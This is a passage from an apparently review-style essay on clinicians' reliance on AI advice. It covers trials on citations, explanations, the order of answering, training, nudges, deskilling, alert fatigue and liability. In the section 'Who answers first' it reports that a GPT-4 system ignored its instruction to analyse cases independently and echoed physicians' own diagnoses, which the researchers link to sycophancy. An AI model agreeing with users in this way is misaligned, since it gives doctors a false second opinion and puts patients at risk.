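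Treatment advice is harder to check than a flag on a scan, and clinicians usually have more options than accepting or rejecting it. Sivaraman and colleagues, cited by Choudhury and colleagues, found that intensive-care clinicians often followed part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part or put off the decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a method that can detect this kind of partial influence. It places critical-care physicians' possible treatments on a two-dimensional grid and sorts each decision by whether the AI mentioned that treatment, a neighbouring one or neither. If a physician plans to give no drug but settles on a small dose after seeing advice to give a large one, the advice has changed the treatment in a way that a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss.

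**Stakes.** None of the experiments put a patient at risk, and participants in the pilot study stood to lose ten points. Emergency and intensive-care clinicians at Emory said they would trust AI less for sicker patients, which suggests they would check its advice more carefully in those cases. But a physician on a ward is tired and interrupted, has other patients waiting, and may be blamed for overriding a warning. These pressures could easily lead physicians to check the advice less, and no experiment here varied the stakes to find out which effect is stronger.

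The experiments look bleak and the trials in clinics look encouraging partly because they measure different things. An experiment with planted errors measures what happens when the AI is wrong, while a screening trial measures the net effect of its right and wrong advice across many thousands of women, most of whom have no cancer. Both can be correct about the same software. A system might find many more cancers overall and still mislead radiologists on the few scans it misreads, and the average would not show what happened to the women whose scans were misread.

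### Labels, ratings and behaviour

Gaube and colleagues found no sign in clinicians' diagnoses that they distrusted AI enough to follow the same advice less often when they thought a machine had produced it. Radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than the same advice labelled as a radiologist's, but the label made no significant difference to how often their diagnoses were correct, whether the advice was right or wrong. Emergency and internal medicine physicians did not rate the AI-labelled advice lower.

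More recent studies have found similar behaviour but different ratings. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed the advice came from. In the X-ray study that used only correct advice, physicians rated advice *higher* when it was labelled as coming from AI than when it was labelled as coming from a human. Across studies, ratings of AI advice have therefore been lower than, equal to and higher than ratings of human advice. The differences may reflect the physicians' specialties or when the studies were done, since a physician who had never used AI in 2021 may well use it daily now.

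Physicians can reasonably ignore whether advice is labelled as coming from software or a radiologist if the two sources are equally reliable, or if the advice can be judged on its content alone. But the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study followed wrong advice from either source, so they can't have been judging the content very well. And if the software and the radiologist have different track records, the label is useful information.

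An earlier experiment by Vinas and colleagues gives another reason to think that the AI label matters less than people suppose. It tested internet users with nearly the same design but did not present the classification as an AI's, and it produced the same pattern. An official-looking category attached to a patient may have misled people in both experiments, and hospitals have always had many such categories.

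The radiologists who marked AI advice down and followed it anyway are one example of a gap between what clinicians report and what they do. Vinas and colleagues found something similar when they asked physicians in their first experiment how reliable the AI had been. The average was 3.65 out of 5, somewhat above neutral. Physicians who rated it as less reliable were no less inclined to treat patients according to its labels, and neither were those with more negative attitudes to AI in general. The researchers had expected both to matter. (With 105 participants they could have missed a small effect, and they asked about reliability only after the last patient, so a physician's view may have changed along the way.)

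Choudhury and colleagues present the pilot study with nurses as a still clearer case, but the rate at which participants accepted wrong recommendations roughly matched their trust ratings. Before learning which recommendations were right, participants rated the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7, yet they accepted half of them. For an easier case, the researchers' statistical model puts average trust at about 4.8 when the recommendation was right and 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, when it was wrong. People who are undecided about a recommendation could be expected to accept it about half of the time.

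The pilot study shows why a hospital can't use such ratings as a safety check, though it doesn't show that people knew the advice was bad and took it anyway. A fall of 0.8 points might look like healthy scepticism in a staff survey, but participants still accepted 374 errors. The rating was already closer to behaviour than most trust surveys, because one of its three questions asked how likely the person was to act on the recommendation.

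Ratings and decisions should also sometimes differ, because a rating concerns only the advice, while a decision compares it with the alternative. A physician who has no idea what is causing a patient's symptoms may think poorly of the AI's suggestion and still prefer it to nothing. A confident dermatologist may think highly of the software but ignore it because they trust their own judgement more. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, physicians felt less sure of their diagnosis when it was wrong, which suggests that some who followed bad advice doubted it but had no better alternative. To interpret a trust rating, researchers would also need to ask people how good they think their own answer is.

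Clinicians can also value AI advice that has no detectable effect on their diagnoses. In the Chinese referral trial, 72 of the 111 specialists called the chatbot useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Yet there was no detectable difference between the diagnoses specialists recorded with and without it. Perhaps the suggestions mostly confirmed what the specialists would have concluded anyway and helped them get there faster, which would fit the shorter consultations. Or the specialists may have overestimated how much the chatbot influenced them, as the radiologists in 2021 may have underestimated how much a supposed AI influenced theirs.

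## Whether explanations, workflows and training improve the choice

Developers and hospitals have tried to help clinicians use AI advice better by giving reasons for the advice, changing when it appears, and training clinicians. Any of these can raise accuracy just by making clinicians follow a good AI more often, without helping them tell right advice from wrong. If a hospital wants only that effect, it can get it more easily by letting the AI decide.

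Clinicians have become more discerning if they accept more correct advice but no more incorrect advice. If their acceptance of both rises by about the same amount, they have only become more compliant. Many studies report only one of these acceptance rates, or neither.

### Citations that seem to support an answer

In August 2026, Chanda and colleagues reported both figures for advice that came with citations. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before it answers a question. One program plans the search and checks whether the passages are sufficient. If they aren't, it searches again, up to three times in all. A language model then answers and lists the passages it used.

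The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, in which the software had highlighted the relevant sentences. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

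When a physician was first wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time (RAIR). When the physician was first right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (RSR). So physicians accepted about 64% of the advice that would correct them and 35% of the advice that would mislead them, which shows some ability to tell the two apart. The picture changes when the decisions are split by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

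| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed to support the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When no citation seemed to support the advice, physicians accepted 34% of the right advice and 8% of the wrong advice. When a citation did seem to support it, they accepted 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice. Acceptance rose by 57 percentage points for wrong advice but only 43 points for right advice, so physicians distinguished right advice from wrong less well when it appeared to be supported.

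The physicians had some reason to give weight to the citations. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority thought the citations supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the rest. Chanda and colleagues attribute the failures to passages that discuss the right disease or drug but lack the evidence that settles the question. These physicians had to read and rate every passage before deciding, and a busy clinician will probably check less carefully.

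Chanda and colleagues stress the danger of wrong answers that look well supported. Their counts also reveal a good deal of under-reliance. CORA was right on 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. They rejected 61 right answers that would have corrected them and accepted 17 wrong ones that misled them. (They also gave up six right answers on which CORA had agreed with them, which is hard to explain.)

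Even a physician who used the citations consistently would have been right less often than CORA. In 219 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. A physician who followed CORA only when a citation seemed to support it would have been right in 146 of these, compared with 171 for one who always followed it, because CORA was right in two thirds of the disagreements where no citation seemed to support it. The physicians could not have known this, since nobody gave them feedback on CORA's answers.

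The study can't show that apparent support caused physicians to give up right answers, because the researchers observed how physicians judged the citations and did not randomly assign good and bad ones. Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who already half believed the answer may have read a vague passage as support for it. The researchers told them to judge the passages separately from the answer and repeated this above every rating, but people can't always follow such an instruction. The 34.8% is also based on only 23 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 17% and 53%.

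The 12-point rise in accuracy is also hard to attribute, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations or took a second look without CORA. The questions all came from the 45% of the original set for which the search program rated the material it found as sufficient, so citations may well be weaker in ordinary use. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them. They also suggest that software should flag weak searches and show whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject.

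### Heat maps, written reasons and certainty scores

In a randomised study with written cases by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. If explanations help clinicians catch errors, they should be most useful against systematic ones, which clinicians have repeated chances to notice. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Written explanations may also persuade physicians without being sound. Bokov and colleagues cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

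The kind of written explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

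| What the radiologists saw | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. The step-by-step output never combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation.)

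Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The figures in the table only weakly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI about as often as those who saw almost none, but they accepted its right diagnoses a little more often.

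GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it didn't. The benefit of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where the output was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, though they point out that this excludes cases where the AI made the most difference. When the AI's diagnosis was right but its reasoning was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 94% of the time. Some of them must have reached it by themselves, but the figure does not suggest that they were checking the steps closely.

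The results for the list of five diagnoses cast doubt on the idea that an explanation should cover the alternatives as well as the recommended option. Radiologists shown this list repeated the AI's wrong first choice far more often than the other groups did. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so physicians stop looking for others. That is plausible, but the AI's first choice was also wrong on more cases in this format, and radiologists might have got some of those cases wrong without the AI. The experiment did not record their answers before they saw the advice, so the AI may not have caused every shared mistake. The results still give good reason to doubt that a list of rival diagnoses will help by itself, though a list whose evidence the physician can check against the scan might do better.

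Certainty scores could help clinicians choose between AI advice and their own judgement if they followed advice with high scores and questioned advice with low ones. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. In testing, the AI classified 81% of images correctly. Participants read ten images alone, then ten more at each of four stages. The software gave suggestions at the first stage, then added probabilities, the suspected location of the tumour and finally areas of high and low certainty.

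When the AI gave its answer a probability below 90%, participants took longer and rated their trust about 0.16 points lower and their agreement about 0.19 points lower on a five-point scale than when they saw no probability. A useful warning should have these effects, provided that the answers with low probabilities are less reliable.

The results do not support the abstract's claim that high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. Trust rose by about 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. The evidence for over-reliance is a drop in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points with high scores. The paper reports this drop as significant but a larger drop of 8.7 points with low scores as not significant, and it does not explain this odd combination. It also does not give separate figures for accepting right and wrong advice, so it can't show whether the scores helped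 participants choose.

*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), an earlier paper with the same design and number of participants, reports that adding more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. Every participant went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have hidden an effect or been mistaken for one.

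### Explanations of treatment advice

Explanations of treatment advice can change how clinicians feel about an AI without changing how often they follow it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make treatment decisions for four patients with sepsis, based on real hospital records. The AI recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians had no AI advice for the first patient and a plain recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw the features that had most influenced how the AI classified the patient's condition. For the fourth, they saw five possible treatments, with the AI's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it.

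Clinicians rated the AI about 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed which features had influenced its recommendation than when it gave only the recommendation. But they chose the same combination of treatments as the AI about 42% of the time in all three conditions that showed its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't see it. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the AI departed from what most clinicians had done, so these figures are a poor guide to how often clinicians would agree with it in general.

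The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show four patterns. Seven never changed a decision because of the AI. Three either took the whole recommendation or made the decision themselves, and two always accepted at least part of it. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might give the fluids but not the vasopressor, choose a different dose, or delay part of the treatment. One preferred to start with fluids and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond.

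Nobody knows which treatment was best for these patients, so the study can't measure either kind of error. But it does show clinicians using an explanation for more than reassurance. One wondered why low blood urea nitrogen would favour fluids over vasopressors, found no good answer and rejected the advice, which may have been good. Pieters's explanation-for-trust is meant to allow this kind of comparison. Explanations also made the cases seem harder, perhaps because they gave clinicians more to think about.

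Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would walk into the room, raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and do an ultrasound. Most experiments rule out this option by making people choose between their own answer and the AI's. Gathering more information may well be the best response to a disagreement, and an explanation that prompts a useful test has helped even if the clinician gets no better at judging the AI.

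Explanations also have only a modest connection with trust outside medicine. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from many fields and found a correlation of about 0.20, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. Even a much stronger correlation would not show that explanations improve decisions, because people might also trust a well-explained system more when it is wrong.

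### Who answers first

A physician can commit to an answer before seeing the AI's opinion or see that opinion first. Committing first protects the physician's independence, at least until the AI's answer appears. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. In both orders, the system could then produce a table showing where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticism of each diagnosis.

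Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on written cases. Those who started with ordinary reference works scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that similarly found suggestions helped most when they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis.

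This doesn't show that seeing the AI first improves physicians' judgement of its advice, because the AI alone averaged 87%, and physicians who followed it more often would score higher without being any better at spotting its mistakes. The trial doesn't report how often either group accepted right and wrong advice. The nearest figures are for the group that answered before consulting the AI. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after consulting it in 52 cases, in 29 of them by at least two points out of four, and fell in 12 cases, all but one by a single point. The balance was similar in Chanda and colleagues' study, where physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

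The trial also helps explain why physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points below the model alone in Goh and colleagues' earlier experiment on the same cases. Those physicians chose what to ask the model. Everett and colleagues had theirs paste in the whole case, and the gap between assisted physicians and the model shrank to a few points. A good part of the earlier gap may therefore have come from how physicians asked, rather than from rejecting right answers. The later group also had more experience with AI. *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's 2025 preprint, reports that 8% of them were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

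When physicians committed to their own answers first, they pasted them into the system along with the case, which had an unexpected drawback. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but it does not seem to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt included them. When the AI went first, its list contained all three diagnoses a physician had given for the same case only 3% of the time. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

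A second opinion that echoes the first is worth much less than it seems. A physician who tells the model she suspects a clot, and finds that it agrees, may count the same evidence twice. A simple technical fix would be for the software to record the physician's answer but withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own. This would keep the two opinions independent, which they were not under either order in the trial.

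Some systems give advice throughout the consultation, so there is no clear first or second opinion. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listened as 13 Spanish family physicians spoke with simulated patients. It displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions, and updated them as the conversation went on. The researchers chose difficult cases and randomly decided in which of the 260 consultations the physician could see the assistant. Physicians could name up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. (The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and physicians in the comparison group had no reference works.)

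The researchers also ran the assistant in the background when physicians couldn't see it, so they could count how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI unprompted. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the physician could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if not. Many of the mistakes that look like over-reliance are therefore ones physicians would have made anyway. The difference suggests some over-reliance, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

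If the AI was right in all the remaining consultations, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 73 of 89 (82%) when the suggestion was visible and in 47 of 73 (64%) when it was hidden. Displaying the suggestions therefore raised agreement with right advice by about 18 points and with wrong advice by about 17. We would expect this if the assistant made physicians more likely to follow its suggestions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Physicians still gained overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong.

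Cusacovich and colleagues report that the assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, but lowered accuracy by eight points in the easiest quarter. This does not show that software should withhold advice on easy cases, because the researchers judged difficulty by how well the unassisted physicians had done. A case that these physicians got right partly by luck would count as easy, and the assisted group would then seem to do worse on it even if the AI had no effect. The same problem exaggerates the gain on hard cases.

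No order of consulting the clinician and the AI has yet made the two together reliably better than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available trials and found that clinicians with AI did not universally outperform AI by itself. In a trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). Perhaps many of the patients would have recovered whatever the clinician decided.

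### Training

A trial in Pakistan is often taken as evidence that teaching clinicians where AI fails helps them. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 60 physicians, of whom 58 completed the study. All of them first took a course. LUMS, the Lahore university that led the research, says the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. The researchers then randomly gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4o as well as the usual resources. Those with access averaged 71.4% on written cases, compared with 42.6% for the others, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

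This is a very large effect of having the AI, and the trial has since appeared in *Nature Health*. But everyone had the training, so the trial can't show what the training added. LUMS nonetheless reports that the study suggests access alone is not enough and that training is essential.

The case for training rests on a comparison with Goh and colleagues' American trial, where access to GPT-4 without such a course raised scores by only two points. That comparison is weak because the Pakistani physicians used a newer version of the model and had far more room to improve, scoring 43% without AI compared with the American physicians' 74%. To find out what training does, researchers would have to randomise the training and give both groups some right and some wrong advice.

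Physicians with GPT-4o did better than the model alone in 31% of cases, which looks like the selective overruling that such a course is meant to teach. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the 31% is probably due to chance, since any two sets of scores will vary from case to case. On average, the model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

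Bad advice can still mislead physicians who have taken such a course. In Qazi and colleagues' other trial, the physicians had also completed 20 hours of training, but those who received advice with deliberate errors scored about 14 points lower than those who did not.

Practice with feedback may do more than instruction or explanation. Rezaeian and colleagues cite an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which learning the outcomes affected trust and performance more strongly and reliably than making the AI interpretable did. But physicians who treated the invented Lyndsay syndrome still followed meaningless labels, even though they saw every patient's outcome. A good exercise would probably concentrate on disagreements. After each one, the trainee would learn who had been right and whether anything visible, such as a blurred image, could have shown it.

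### Nudges

A nudge tries to change behaviour at the moment of decision without removing any options, and it takes far less time than a 20-hour course. In June 2026 the same group posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues), a randomised trial of accuracy reminders and colour-coded signals of the AI's certainty. The two nudges could work quite differently.

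An accuracy reminder is the same for every case, so it doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. It may make physicians look more carefully at all of them, which would help if the cases contain evidence of the AI's errors, or it may only make them follow the AI less. In the invented example of 1,000 scans, the clinician with a RAIR and RSR of 0.6 followed the AI on 128 of the 240 disagreements, rightly on 96 and wrongly on 32. This clinician was right on 864 scans overall. If a reminder made the clinician follow the AI in a quarter fewer of these disagreements, without getting better at choosing when to follow it, they would follow it rightly on 72 scans and wrongly on 24. Over-reliance would fall by a quarter, but the clinician would be right on only 848 scans overall.

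If researchers counted only how often physicians accept wrong advice, that reminder would look like an improvement. They also have to give physicians correct advice and count how often physicians reject it.

Colour-coded signals vary from case to case, so they can help physicians decide which advice to question. If amber reliably marked the scans on which the software does badly, a physician could follow the green flags and look again at the amber ones. This requires the certainty scores behind the colours to be lower on those scans. If the software gives blurred scans the same scores as sharp ones, a blur it mistakes for a clot will get a green signal, and the physician will be more likely to treat it as a clot.

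## When human judgement stops being a real alternative

A reminder or an amber signal helps only if the physician can look again and act on what they see. A clinician has a real alternative to AI advice if they can form their own judgement, have the time and information to do so, and can act on it without undue penalty. The software may still have an "override" button long after one of these conditions has stopped being met.

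It is fair to penalise a physician who dismisses a correct AI flag without opening the scan. But a penalty is undue if the physician looked carefully and made a reasonable mistake, or if overruling the AI is much riskier for the physician than following it, regardless of whether the AI is right.

### Whether clinicians keep the ability

The main evidence that AI can erode clinicians' ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark these growths at the end of 2021. The centres belonged to a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations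 from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

Before AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

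But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or seen patients with fewer adenomas. A further reason for doubt is that doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of the examinations with AI in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Either something unrelated to AI had lowered detection, or the doctors had become less attentive even when the software was on.

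Budzyń and colleagues also suggest, from the same figures, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had got worse at working without it. That is possible, but it assumes that AI caused the fall. The fall may also have mattered less for patients than it seems, since the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 and 0.062) and slightly more cancers (eight and six).

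Doctors can also fail to use a skill they still have. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers who read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. Readers don't lose their skill that quickly, so this looks like a lapse of attention. Attention might return as soon as a hospital changes how people work, without the retraining that lost skill would require.

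Later studies of colonoscopy have not confirmed a lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

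| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they showed no measurable learning from it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well at the end as at the beginning. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors' results make a fall as steep as the Polish one unlikely.

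Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Two other differences could matter as much. The Norwegian study left out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. AI had also not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection, so they may never have come to depend on it.

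Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, observed a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI did not decline. But a letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors working without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. It is hard to believe that this distraction makes experienced doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers. Nobody randomised the patients, so a difference between the two groups of patients seems more likely. Still, a rising adenoma count is clearly not enough to show that doctors still find the growths that matter most.

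This evidence all concerns one procedure, and mostly doctors who learned it without AI. People who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. The nearest experiment comes from outside medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz about the task, compared with 67% for those without one, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors. A trainee who always reads chest scans with AI flags on may likewise be weakest at noticing a wrong flag. In a survey Lenharo cites, 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says researchers need more studies to confirm the effect.

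### Time, information and specialists

Even a physician who reads scans well has no real alternative to the AI if she has no time to read them. Poor software can use up that time with false alerts. Hundreds of American hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez summarises a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model caught only a third of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right. At that rate, a nurse would have to investigate about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

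A nurse in that position will soon be tempted to dismiss every alert, which would be correct 88% of the time and disastrous for the patients whose alerts were right. The nurse also lacks the information to do better. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and they would need the outcomes of many patients to discover that the model misses two thirds of cases.

AI may be most useful where the human alternative is weakest, such as in hospitals without specialists. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested AI support for treatment decisions after a stroke. With this support, correct decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists, while expert specialists showed no clear gain. The non-specialists were presumably also the least able to spot a bad recommendation. But that seems a poor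 reason to deny the help to a small hospital that has no stroke specialist to check the advice. A video link to a specialist would restore part of the human alternative, at least when the doctor and the software disagree.

Some AI systems are designed to work without a specialist. In a trial with 900 people who had diabetes, an AI system examined photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and no specialist reviewed its answers at the time. According to Sánchez, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. At that rate, it would wrongly clear about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. The family doctor who runs the test usually can't read the photograph, so they can't choose between the system's reading and their own. They can only choose between using the system and referring every patient to an eye clinic, where the wait may be long enough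 to cause harm.

Triage systems vary in how much human judgement they displace. In a trial at four stroke centres, software looked for a blocked large artery on brain scans and alerted the treatment team through a group messaging system. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner, though the trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of the messaging. A false alarm takes up some of the team's time, but doctors still look at the scan before they operate. Software that moves a scan down the queue is more dangerous, because doctors then look at it later.

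### The price of disagreeing

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that mock jurors sided against radiologists more often when AI had flagged the abnormality they missed than when it had agreed with them. In one invented case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the patient suffered irreversible damage. When the AI had flagged the bleeding, 72.9% of jurors sided against the radiologist. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided against the radiologist. The study was published in *NEJM AI*, and its lead author was Michael Bernstein of Brown University.

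These percentages don't show how much the disagreement itself counted against the radiologist, because many jurors would side with a badly injured patient anyway. The jurors' reaction is not plainly unfair, since a radiologist who sees a flag has had a warning that a colleague without AI has not. But jurors never hear about the flags that the same radiologist rightly dismissed, because those patients come to no harm and don't sue. If nine flags in ten are false, dismissing one after a careful look is reasonable, even if that flag turns out to be correct. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. A record of the software's mistakes can therefore help clinicians decide when to overrule it and help courts judge whether they were right to do so.

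Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could lower a physician's legal risk, but this protects only physicians who have time to do it. Others may order a further test to protect themselves. The patient with the chest scan could then receive a second dose of radiation to rule out a clot the physician never thought was there.

Following the AI isn't safe either. Sánchez notes that a clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Daniel Sokol, whose article Sánchez cites for this, advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected the advice, and to give a reason other than that the system produced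 it. Clinicians can only do this honestly if they had such a reason, and a physician who had 20 seconds for the scan would not have had time to form one.

The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on its wording, such a law could weaken human judgement as an alternative to AI advice. If it protects physicians who follow an incorrect AI flag but not those who overrule a correct one, following the flag will always be the safer choice for the physician. A law that preserved the choice would protect physicians who reasoned carefully, whether they followed the flag or overruled it.

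Patients may also penalise physicians, but for using AI at all rather than for disagreeing with it. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 Americans advertisements for fictional family doctors. Some participants read that the doctors used AI for diagnosis and treatment, and others read that they never did. Participants rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book an appointment or follow the doctor's treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion. The doctor's age, sex and race made little difference to this penalty, but it was larger among participants under 45.

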